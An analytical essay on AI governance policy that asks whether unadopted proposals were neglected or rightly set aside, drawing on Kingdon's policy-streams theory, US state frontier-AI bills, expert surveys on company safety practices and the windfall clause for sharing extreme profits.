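# Were unadopted AI governance proposals overlooked or rightly set aside?

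## How AI governance proposals find sponsors or fail to

An AI governance proposal is a specific rule, institution or commitment suggested for governing artificial intelligence, such as a law that makes companies report accidents or a public body that inspects AI models. Researchers have written hundreds of them since about 2018. Most never became a draft law, found an organisation to push for them or reached a decision-maker. One explanation is that many were good and lacked only advocates or the right moment. The other is that they were premature, unenforceable or dependent on very fast AI progress, and so were rightly set aside. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what proposals normally go through and how rarely they are adopted in any field.

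Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and legislators mostly identify these companies by how much compute they use. California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations if the developer also had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of state and international rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models were above the California threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen were between the two thresholds.

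### From idea to enforcement

A proposal starts as an idea, often a single sentence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that AI developers share more information about AI incidents. That recommendation is too general to obey or break, so a detailed design has to settle what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom and how fast. The answers vary widely. S.B. 1047, an earlier Californian bill, gave developers 72 hours. S.B. 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models has four deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to a person's health, rights or property.

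Someone then has to turn the design into legal text, and the proposal needs a sponsor, meaning an organisation, legislator, company or government body that spends its own resources to get it adopted. State senator Scott Wiener sponsored S.B. 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. A proposal can also be adopted without a statute, as when a company takes on a commitment or an agency starts a programme. Enforcement comes last and requires an authority that can detect and punish breaches.

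The stages need not come in that order, and a proposal can drop back. CSIS traces one such proposal, a duty to have an outside evaluator test a model, through several states. Legislators added it to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. New York's RAISE Act began with the same duty and lost it after fierce opposition. Illinois then approved it in 2026, in S.B. 315. That the provision failed twice and succeeded once within about a year is a reason for caution about treating a single failure as a final judgment on a proposal.

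A researcher can usually come up with the idea for a proposal and much of its design alone. After that, someone else has to sponsor it, and some advocates call proposals that stall at this point "orphaned".

### The size of the pool

The field had few proposals in its early years. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, complained that leaders of governments and firms were asking for policy guidance while scholars paid the subject almost no attention. He responded with a research agenda in three parts: the technical landscape (what AI can do and how fast it may improve), the politics among firms, governments and publics, and the ideal institutions for governing advanced AI. This agenda does not belong among the unadopted proposals, because it consists of questions. For instance, Dafoe asked what international arrangements would keep firms and countries from racing each other dangerously, whereas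 a proposal would have to name the arrangement. He also told readers not to expect strong advice about which work should come first.

Brundage and colleagues came closer two years later. Their report grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and contains ten recommendations, each addressed to a type of actor, such as AI developers, standards bodies or government funders. The recommendations are at very different stages of development. One is to set up a task force to research how outside audits of AI systems might work and who would pay, so the audits themselves still had to be designed. Another is for one or more AI companies to measure in great detail the compute used in a single project, which a willing company could have started without anyone's permission. No recommendation names a particular company or agency.

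The best-known count of AI governance proposals, 443, comes from a database that Abi Olvera compiled with the think tank Rethink Priorities between mid-2022 and early 2023. She drew on private Google documents, correspondence, public reports and another organisation's collection, looking mainly for US policies that might reduce catastrophic risk from AI and might be feasible within five to ten years. Where possible, each idea has a rating from very low to very high for impact, feasibility and specificity, and another for confidence in the impact score.

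Olvera warned that some of the 443 ideas in the database had low or even negative expected impact. Most of the ratings were made quickly, without careful analysis, and the database had no column for the harm an idea might do. Some entries duplicated others. She also limited access to people already working in the field, partly because she feared that outsiders would misunderstand the ideas or act on ones that specialists did not favour. Some of the ideas had appeared in public reports, but legislators looking for something to sponsor could not have browsed the collection, so it is hard to blame them for overlooking it.

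Other lists are shorter, such as the twelve ideas for US policy that Luke Muehlhauser published in 2023, and one is far longer. In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain, and received 10,068 submissions. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, picks out 721 submissions as the most likely to contain substantive ideas. IFP used AI software to extract 4,784 recommendations from these. The figure is not comparable with Olvera's, because many of the recommendations call for much the same action and because it includes 1,129 on infrastructure, such as faster permits for power lines, against 605 on gathering evidence about AI's risks. Still, about 12% were addressed to the Department of Commerce, so this one consultation probably produced several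 hundred requests to that department.

### Streams and windows

The standard account of why policy ideas wait to be adopted comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government and published his theory in 1984. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, he described policymaking as three processes, or streams, that run side by side, rather than a sequence in which a policymaker notices a problem, officials work out the options and the policymaker picks the best one. In the problem stream, attention jumps from one problem to another, often after an accident or a scandal. In the policy stream, specialists write, criticise and rewrite solutions, mostly with no particular crisis in view. In the politics stream, elections, the public mood and the balance of power in Congress change what policymakers want to do and can do.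 Major change needs a problem that has people's attention, a workable solution that already exists, and politicians with both motive and opportunity, all at the same time. The short period in which this happens is called a policy window.

Attention can shift in days, while a solution may take years of what Kingdon called softening, as one group after another revises it. He thought an idea survives only if it looks technically feasible, fits the values of the specialists, has a tolerable cost, is acceptable to the public and stands a reasonable chance with elected politicians. If work on a solution begins only when the crisis does, attention has often moved elsewhere by the time the solution is ready. So advocates prepare early and, in Kingdon's words, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Cairney and Zahariadis add that policymakers may give a problem sustained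 attention only once they know that a solution exists. A field without finished designs may therefore struggle to get its problems noticed at all.

Only some of Kingdon's tests measure the quality of an idea. A proposal that fails on feasibility or cost has a defect, but one that fails only because the politicians of the day are unreceptive may be sound. Neither is adopted, so an outside observer cannot tell them apart by the outcome.

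Later versions of the theory give the sponsor a larger part. *Travelling Far and Wide?*, which applies the theory to autocracies, includes the condition that at least one elected leader, such as the responsible minister, must actively support the idea and try to build a majority for it. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reviews work by Herweg and colleagues that splits the window in two. In the agenda window, a problem is matched with a solution to produce a proposal. Politicians then bargain over whether to adopt the proposal in the decision window, where party numbers and vetoes matter. S.B. 1047 got through the agenda window but failed in the decision window when Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

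A disaster does not guarantee a window either. Signé cites Birkland's finding that the effect of a dramatic event depends on the policy field, including whether organised groups are ready to mobilise over it. He also reports a 2024 study by Schiff, who found that public attention to AI on social media leads congressional attention only when people are discussing the economic side of AI, not its ethics. Catastrophic risk does not fit neatly into either category, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to it.

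Existing proposals can gain support when a scandal draws attention to the problem they address, as happened in November 2026. A scandal around the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia drew attention to the company's sales to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe how it strengthened a push in Congress to write chip export limits into the annual defense bill. The legislators behind that push drew on at least four existing bills.

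The theory's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome, since one can always say afterwards that the window was open or shut. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether Kingdon left more than a flexible metaphor, and Signé credits them with tying each stream to measurable things, such as sudden changes in social indicators or the amount of organised opposition. Without such measures, saying that a particular proposal's time had not come does not explain why it failed.

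### How often ideas become policy

Most ideas in ordinary politics are never adopted, so an AI proposal's failure is weak evidence that it was overlooked. Cairney and Zahariadis write that the supply of possible solutions is almost unlimited, that policymakers consider few of them, and that most windows of opportunity close before anyone has used them. The great majority of bills in the US Congress never become law, even though each has a text and a legislator behind it, which most AI proposals lack.

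State legislatures allow a closer comparison. US states have introduced hundreds of AI bills in recent years, and CSIS examined six on frontier AI in detail. By June 2026, California, New York and Illinois had each approved one, Newsom had vetoed S.B. 1047, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending. This high approval rate can't be generalized, because CSIS chose the bills for comparison rather than sampling them, and all six had already come further than nearly anything in Olvera's database.

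The six do show which kind of bill passes. S.B. 1047 would have put duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, and it included a requirement for the full shutdown of dangerous models. S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers, contain no shutdown requirement and mostly require companies to disclose the kinds of safety measures that leading firms already had. Such softening makes adoption hard to score, because an idea can pass in a much weaker form than its author proposed.

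Adoption does not prove merit either, because when a policy window opens, policymakers can adopt a bad proposal as easily as a good one if the bad one is available. *The COVID-19 exams fiasco across the UK* describes two occasions when policymakers responded quickly to events outside their control and settled on solutions that did not resolve the problem.

### The political climate, 2018 to 2026

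In 2018 Dafoe called scholarly attention to the subject negligible. Five years later, after the release of ChatGPT, many governments were concerned about safety. CSIS recounts that OpenAI called for licensing powerful models, the EU reworked its draft AI Act to cover them, President Biden issued an executive order on AI risks and Britain hosted an international safety summit. In 2025 the emphasis moved to innovation and investment. The Paris summit that February had "action" in its title where the British one had "safety", and President Trump's AI Action Plan of July criticised "red tape and onerous regulation", although California and New York enacted their lighter laws the same year. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then explored government review of such models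 before release, and in June settled for a voluntary scheme. Between July and September there was a series of incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.

Lau and colleagues put the new majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats and outside groups signalled they would examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, with plans to help write bills.

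The Democrats' midterm win in both chambers of Congress looks like an agenda window for unadopted AI governance proposals, but not necessarily a decision window. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that Trump vowed on election night to veto Democratic legislation, though Landers (2026), in *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress*, reports that he also promised to work across the aisle. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, and the Democrats have neither. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments.

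## The two explanations and the evidence that would separate them

The new Congress will have time for only a few of the unadopted AI proposals. Which ones deserve a second look depends partly on why nobody took them up, and people who work on AI governance disagree about that.

### The argument that good proposals lacked advocates

Advocates who believe that the field neglected good proposals reason roughly as follows:

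1. Politics is noisy and contested, so a good idea does not spread on its own. Someone has to promote it.
2. AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate.
3. As a result, most proposals never get a draft, whether a bill, a clause for a company's charter or a letter for an official to sign.
4. Nobody shows these proposals to the people who have the power to adopt them.
5. Many of the proposals are good.

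If all five premises are true, the proposals went unadopted because too few people were drafting and promoting them, and the remedy is to move money and jobs from research to advocacy.

The claim that ideas need promoters agrees with Kingdon's account, in which advocates wait near government with a finished solution. The claim about drafts is plausible too, because a busy legislator can do little with a general suggestion. If a researcher recommends that owners of advanced AI chips register the chips' locations, a congressional aide still has to work out which department collects the reports, how often and with what staff. If the researcher instead proposes that the Department of Energy hire three people to compile yearly reports on two named types of chip, the aide can hand the proposal to the congressional lawyers who draft bills.

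Drafting a bill also exposes defects in a proposal. When the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote a model bill, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the office it created. The group then learned that NIST, the federal standards agency, does not regulate anyone and did not want enforcement work. A literature review would probably not have revealed this.

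The ratio of three researchers to one advocate is the advocates' own estimate. Nobody knows the right ratio, and it may well be higher than three to one in a young field that is still working out what to ask for. The estimate would support the argument only if there were also evidence that one more advocate would have achieved more than one more researcher.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that many of the proposals are good, which advocates support mainly with examples, such as compulsory insurance for AI developers or a crisis hotline between the United States and China. They concede that some of these examples may be weak. For insurance, they also list unanswered questions, including how much a developer should carry, which harms the policy should cover, and how victims would be paid if a huge claim bankrupted the insurer. Until such questions are answered, nobody can tell whether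 a proposal is good.

### The argument for filtering

Critics reply that a field should produce far more proposals than it develops into drafts, and discard some at every stage. They argue that the value of policies is probably heavy-tailed, meaning that a few account for most of the benefit, while others that look promising turn out to be impractical, harmful or impossible to judge with any confidence. For example, insurance might make AI companies more careless, since someone else would pay for the damage. Easier visas for foreign AI researchers might let in spies. Voluntary industry standards might create a false sense of security.

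One critic sorted eleven unadopted policies along these lines, quickly and without claiming professional expertise. Three looked robustly good: the hotline, the monitoring of compute, and government permission for AI companies to agree on safety standards without breaking antitrust law. A fourth, a promise by companies to share extreme profits, looked good but less pressing. These are one person's intuitions, and they support the filtering view less than they seem to, because a working filter would have passed the hotline on to someone who could design it in detail, and advocates say no one had worked out a detailed design.

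Heavy tails increase both the benefit of careful selection and the harm of careless selection. If a field drops 95% of its proposals without looking at them, it has a 95% chance of dropping the best one. So heavy tails justify the way the field treated its proposals only if somebody looked at them before dropping them.

Advocates answer that they accept filtering, and agree that the field should propose five or ten times as many ideas as it drafts. But they object to spending five or ten times as much *time* on proposing as on drafting, because coming up with an idea should take much less time than writing it up as law.

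This narrows the disagreement to how researchers spend their time. If they mostly produce more ideas, the complaint is sound, because a longer list does not help a field that never chooses from it. If they mostly test whether existing ideas would work, they are doing the filtering. How much insurance a developer needs and whether inspectors could detect a secret training run are both research questions, and a bill written before they are answered will contain guesses.

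### Triage when nobody decided anything

Neglect means passing over a proposal without weighing it properly, when it was worth pursuing on what was known at the time. Triage means setting a proposal aside because other uses of effort were better, for reasons that held up on what was known at the time. These definitions do not cover every case, because each combines a judgment about the proposal with a claim about how people treated it. Someone may weigh a good proposal and reject it for a bad reason, which is a mistake but not neglect. A bad proposal may also go nowhere without anyone examining it. This is luck rather than triage, and it is a poor defence of the field because it gives no reason to trust the same process with the next proposal.

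No one in AI governance has the job of triaging proposals, as a nurse or doctor triages patients in a hospital. Hundreds of researchers, funders and legislative aides each decide what to work on next, and almost none of them write down what they decided against. Their choices can still amount to triage if the people who could have acted on a proposal knew of it and had a sound reason to prefer something else. The proposal was overlooked if those people had never heard of it, or if everyone assumed that someone else had checked it.

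Funders came closest to making a central decision. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, explained in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that its grants supported research and advocacy on "the few intermediate goals we've come to think are clearly worth pursuing", along with scholarships, training and similar work. He added that the foundation had struggled since about 2015 to find grants with high returns. This deliberate restraint suggests that at least one funder had thought about when advocacy was worth funding. But it is weak evidence about any single proposal, because a funder can be cautious about advocacy in general without having considered a specific idea such as a crisis hotline.

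### Six tests

Six kinds of evidence could help to tell neglect from triage in a particular case.

| Evidence | What to expect after neglect | What to expect after triage |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded decision | No funder, official or company explained why it declined | Someone able to act weighed the proposal and gave reasons that held up |
| Specialists' ratings at the time | High scores for both value and feasibility | Low scores, or deep disagreement, on at least one of the two |
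| Cheap preparation | Nobody did the few days or weeks of work that the next step required | People drafted or costed the proposal and met a serious obstacle |
| Changed conditions | The proposal finds a sponsor as soon as somebody promotes it | It stays dormant, or returns only once the missing technology, institution or political support exists |
| Other sponsors | Another state, country or company adopts it without special difficulty | Others who examine it also decline or drop it |
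| Results where someone tried it | It works about as well as its authors hoped | It has little effect, is easy to evade or does harm |

The most direct evidence is a recorded decision by someone with the power to adopt the proposal, but few proposals have one. Governor Newsom's veto of S.B. 1047 is an exception. Even then, the stated reason may not be the real one. For example, a company that does not want to make a commitment can cite legal risk whether or not the risk is serious.

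Checking whether anyone did the quick preparatory work is useful because it can rule out the most common excuse, scarcity. In triage, people set a proposal aside because their limited effort does more good elsewhere. That can justify not spending three years negotiating a treaty, but it hardly justifies not spending a week drafting a letter. If a field wrote hundreds of papers and no one wrote the letter, scarcity does not explain the omission. Fear of harm, one of Olvera's reasons for restricting access to her database, still might, because a finished draft is easier to act on than a rough idea.

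A proposal's fate under other sponsors also needs careful reading, because a proposal can lose a political fight. New York dropped a requirement for outside evaluation that Illinois later approved. Legislators had drafted and debated the requirement, so it was not overlooked. But if opponents simply had more influence in New York than in Illinois, it was not set aside on its merits either.

Evidence about changed conditions, other sponsors and results is also limited because it arrives after the decision. It can show whether a proposal was good, but whether passing it over was neglect or triage depends on what people could have known at the time. Hindsight distorts that judgment in both directions. After an accident, a rule that would have prevented it looks obvious, and its earlier opponents look negligent. The failure of a proposal that has lain dormant for years looks inevitable, although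 people may have had good reason to try it at the time.

### Why a revival is weak evidence of neglect

Supporters of a dormant proposal are likely to feel vindicated when it returns as a bill, an official programme or a company commitment. A small calculation, using only illustrative numbers, shows why they should be cautious.

Suppose the field has passed over 100 proposals, 30 through neglect and 70 through triage, leaving aside mistakes and luck for simplicity. Over the next several years, 30% of the neglected proposals and 20% of the others return, which makes 9 revivals from the first group and 14 from the second. Neglected proposals are therefore 9 of the 23 that returned, or 39%. For a reader who knows nothing else about a proposal, learning that it returned raises the chance that it was neglected by only nine percentage points, from 30%.

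Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds of neglect after a revival = odds before × (chance of revival after neglect ÷ chance of revival after triage)

= 30/70 × 0.30/0.20 ≈ 0.64

Odds of 0.64 to 1 are a probability of 39%. The strength of the evidence is the ratio 0.30/0.20, or 1.5. If the ratio were 1, a revival would be no evidence at all. The true ratio is probably not far above 1, because proposals return for many reasons unrelated to earlier neglect. A technology matures, a new party wins an election, or legislators take up a weaker version without the original's faults. Serious accidents matter especially, because they would make legislators more receptive to sound and unsound proposals alike. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, by Brandt and Segal, describes a 2026 survey of foreign policy experts in which more than 70% named a serious AI accident as the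 most likely trigger for change.

A revival is much better evidence that a proposal was neglected when nothing has changed except that someone drafted the proposal and promoted it. Suppose that 6 of the 9 neglected proposals returned this way, and only 2 of the 14 others. A proposal that returned this way would then have a 6 in 8, or 75%, chance of having been neglected. It is therefore useful to check what else had changed by the time a proposal came back.

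The example also shows that a historian who looked only at revivals would miss 70% of the neglected proposals, because 21 of the 30 never return. Advocates who list only stalled proposals make the opposite mistake, because their lists can't show how many similar ideas found a sponsor in the ordinary way. A researcher can avoid both problems by starting from a list completed before the outcomes were known and following every proposal on it.

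### Specialists' ratings at the time

Surveys of specialists are the best available record of what people in the field believed before they knew how things would turn out. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term consequences, and received 107 responses. The survey asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 goals. This separates neglect from triage better than asking whether a goal is desirable, because respondents have to consider how money is used. Respondents also gave their overall plan for managing AI, their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe and the date by which they expected AI to transform society.

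The survey defined an intermediate goal as one more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Its comparison from global health was developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. A high rating for a goal would therefore not mean that specialists favoured any one proposal for reaching it. The public announcement described the survey's design but did not rank the 53 goals. Rethink Priorities put the results in a shared folder, at first gave access only on request, and asked readers to follow a policy on sharing them. A legislative aide was therefore unlikely to come across the specialists' views on each goal.

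One of the survey's authors later regretted its timing, because respondents answered before ChatGPT and the policy windows that followed. Rethink Priorities expected later readers to notice odd omissions. But the timing helps in judging whether proposals were neglected, because the answers cannot contain hindsight about 2023.

The fullest public ratings come from a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published as *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of the 92 invited experts from AI companies, universities and civil society responded. They rated 50 statements about what companies that aim to build AGI should do, from -2 (strongly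 disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

They agreed with nearly everything. The mean across all 50 statements was 1.39, only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement, and even the least popular statement had a positive average. The order of the statements is more informative. A selection from the full ranking, which Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues published in *New Survey*, shows the pattern:

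| What companies should do | Rank of 50 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying a model | 1 | 1.9 |
| Commission third-party audits of models | 3 | 1.8 |
| Report accidents and near misses to state actors and other companies | 10 | 1.7 |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 16 | 1.6 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor in advance | 43 | 1.1 |
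| Notify a state actor before deploying a powerful model | 46 | 0.9 |
| Let researchers from rival companies examine a model before deployment | 48 | 0.7 |
| Notify rival companies before deploying a powerful model | 50 | 0.4 |

Respondents supported companies hiring outside auditors and reporting accidents. They were much less supportive of companies giving advance notice to outsiders they had not hired, whether governments, rivals or people a model might harm. The rule that companies should avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing ones drew the most opposition, at just over 16%, and ranked 49th. Scrutiny by rivals drew the next most, at 15.4%.

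The low rank of registering training runs is only weak support for triage, even though governments cannot license or halt training they do not know about. Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons, but they guessed that respondents were unsure which state body would receive the registrations, which the statement deliberately left open. If they guessed right, the score was low more because the proposal lacked detail than because the idea was flawed, which is roughly what advocates of drafting would expect.

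The high scores have problems too. The researchers suspected that the abstract wording raised agreement, since it is easier to favour audits in general than a particular audit by a particular body at a particular price. The median respondent gave about 45 ratings in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds each, which is too little time to weigh a proposal. Respondents could also endorse everything, because the survey didn't make them choose between proposals. And the researchers had taken some of the statements from what leading companies were already doing, so part of the agreement was approval of existing practice.

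A larger survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), reached similar results. It collected views on 27 measures from 76 experts on subjects including AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes and weapons of mass destruction. Three measures stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. For each of four kinds of risk, more than 60% of the experts agreed that these measures would be effective, and more than 40% included them in their preferred combination. Advance registration of training runs again rated low.

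The experts assumed when they answered that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well. This is a reasonable way to measure potential, but it leaves out critics' most common objection, that nobody could enforce the rule. A measure can therefore score highly and still deserve to be set aside.

### Surveys that ask about feasibility

Three other surveys asked separately about desirability and feasibility, or something close to them, and their results are less favourable to ambitious proposals. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds with feedback in between. RAND, an American research institute, ran the study in January and February 2025 with 24 US experts, who assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures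 over three rounds. The experts found most categories of uncertain desirability and feasibility, and by the end they had grown more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards highest, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what lowest.

In GovAI's earlier survey, 98% of respondents agreed that companies should commission third-party audits. The two results are compatible, because it is not always useful to require a good practice by law. But the panels were different people, and American politics had turned against regulation in the meantime, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to the question. The RAND panel's doubts did not settle the matter either, since Illinois approved mandatory outside evaluation the following year. That approval is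 still consistent with the researchers' advice to look to the states and to voluntary action because federal measures were unlikely.

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) found a similar split among 29 European experts, most of them from universities, think tanks and EU institutions, whom they questioned in two rounds in mid-2024. The experts tended to see the policies they wanted most, such as a larger role for citizens, as less probable and less feasible. They also largely agreed that whether AI rules stay useful will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on technical details or scope. If they are right, a shortage of legal drafts was only part of what held proposals back, because even a well-written rule needs an authority with the staff and the will to enforce it.

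*Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research, offers the clearest model for sorting proposals. Specialists scored areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and for tractability, meaning how much progress a given effort could bring. Multiplying the two scores gave each area a "promise" score of at most 25. Eight areas rated highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years, including supply chain security and methods for finding what a model knows but does not reveal. An area that scored 5 for importance and 2 for tractability would get 10 points, while one that scored 4 on both would get 16. Passing over the more important area would then be triage in the full sense, and the judgment could change with $100 million. No comparable public survey has similarly scored a long list of AI governance proposals, and Olvera's quick ratings are no substitute for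 one.

Other surveys from 2026 measured concern about AI more than the merits of particular remedies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The study did not assess how effective or feasible individual measures would be. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, most respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. High concern strengthens the case for doing something, but it does not justify adopting a proposal that would not work.

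### What one community's opinion can show

Many of the people who filled in the early surveys knew one another. GovAI's researchers acknowledged that their choice of experts was probably biased towards people they knew. Of the 33 respondents who allowed Schuett and colleagues to name them, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and three were staff or advisers of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had also commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey. The named respondents include Dafoe, Muehlhauser and Shahar Avin, who helped lead the writing of the ten recommendations of 2020, so some of the people rating proposals had written proposals themselves.

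Agreement among people who read the same papers and attend the same meetings is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people. If the errors of any two of the 51 respondents have a correlation of 0.2, again an illustrative figure, their average rating is about as reliable as that of five independent respondents. They could share errors about anything their community takes for granted, including how fast AI will improve, and about politics, in which most of them did not work.

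A sample from a single community is still the right one for telling neglect from triage. Both explanations concern how the people in a position to develop a proposal treated it, and in 2022 and 2023 many of those people belonged to this community. If they rated a proposal highly but did not draft it, they neglected it by their own standards, whatever legislators would have thought of it. A poor rating would show that they had at least formed a view, though the view may have been wrong.

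By that standard, the surveys show little sign of wholesale neglect. Third-party audits and incident reporting scored near the top, and both found sponsors in state legislatures within about two years. Advance registration of training runs scored low in both surveys that asked about it. But the GovAI statements covered only what companies should do, and left out a promise to share extreme profits, antitrust permission for cooperation on safety, chip tracking and an international ban on superintelligence. When asked what was missing, respondents suggested 50 more practices, only two of which came from more than one person.

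## The windfall clause: a promise to share extreme profits

GovAI's survey left out the promise to share extreme profits, although GovAI's own researchers had worked out the idea three years earlier. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggested that AI firms sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if these ever reached a nearly unprecedented size. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed the idea in 2014, and the 2020 report added a payment schedule, a legal analysis and three sketches of a body that could distribute the money. The researchers were concerned that AI might replace most human work while a handful of firms kept the proceeds.

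### How much a firm would owe

The payment depends on a firm's yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
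| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues considered a firm that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they expected world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm would give nothing on its first $268 billion of profit, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). In total, it would give $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

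The schedule is an illustration rather than a firm proposal, but it is designed so that the total owed rises smoothly and a firm always keeps more by earning more. The 1% bracket gets a firm used to paying while the sums are small, and a firm that has already paid will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound. When the clause was proposed, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Apple's 2018 profit, about 0.06% of world output, was too small.

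World output is now well over $100 trillion a year, so payments would start at somewhat more than $100 billion of annual profit, and the 20% rate at more than $1 trillion. Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), and Reuters put Anthropic's revenue run rate above $65 billion in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Both reports cited unnamed sources, and their unaudited figures scale up recent revenue to a full year. Even if all that revenue were profit, neither company would owe anything.

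Nvidia is closer to the lowest trigger. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) implies revenue of about $385 billion a year, so Nvidia would pass the trigger if a third of that were pre-tax profit. It would still owe only 1% of the excess. The 20% bracket is much further off. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, written around the end of 2024, even the most profitable company in the world at the time was several hundred billion dollars short of it.

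### Why the time of signing matters

A firm has a reason to sign only while a windfall looks remote. The shorter conference version of *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) assumed that a firm had a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion every year forever. Discounting at about 10% a year, it put the expected cost as of 2019 at $649 million. At exactly 10% the cost is nearer $1 billion, which does not affect the argument. For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million in that year alone.

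The low expected cost is also why O'Keefe and colleagues thought American directors could lawfully agree to the clause. Courts judge a company's spending by what it could expect at the time. In 2005, when investors valued Facebook at about $100 million, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The grant was reasonable in 2005 because such a gain was unlikely.

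The expected cost of signing rises steeply as a windfall becomes nearer and more likely. In an illustrative case where the same payments start in 2035 and the chance of owing them is 10%, a firm signing in 2026 would take on an expected cost of more than $200 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that "the clock is ticking", because a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less willing to sign, which also implies that the firms most willing to sign are the least likely to pay.

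### Investors, taxes and growth

Investors might prefer a rival that has made no such promise, which would put the more public-spirited firm at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues called this a valid concern. They suggested paying the beneficiaries in shares instead of cash, and letting the firm sell new investors preferred shares with a prior claim on the windfall.

A former equity analyst objected that paying in shares changes little, because a company can spend cash to buy back shares of the same value. The analyst also argued that a prior claim matters in bankruptcy, when the clause would owe nothing anyway, and that if new shares are exempt from the clause, a start-up can keep issuing them until the clause covers only about 1% of the company. O'Keefe later favoured a special class of very low-ranking shares, issued when the firm signs and held in trust. That may make the promise easier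 to enforce, but an investor would still subtract the expected payments from the firm's value.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modelled firms competing to build AI that transforms the economy. They found that firms gain from joining a clause in many scenarios, though firms must also believe that the promises are credible. Larks, in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argued that if the winning firm's managers control the donations, they are the main beneficiaries and the clause gives them another reason to hurry. An independent recipient would remove much of this incentive, so the objection applies to badly drafted clauses.

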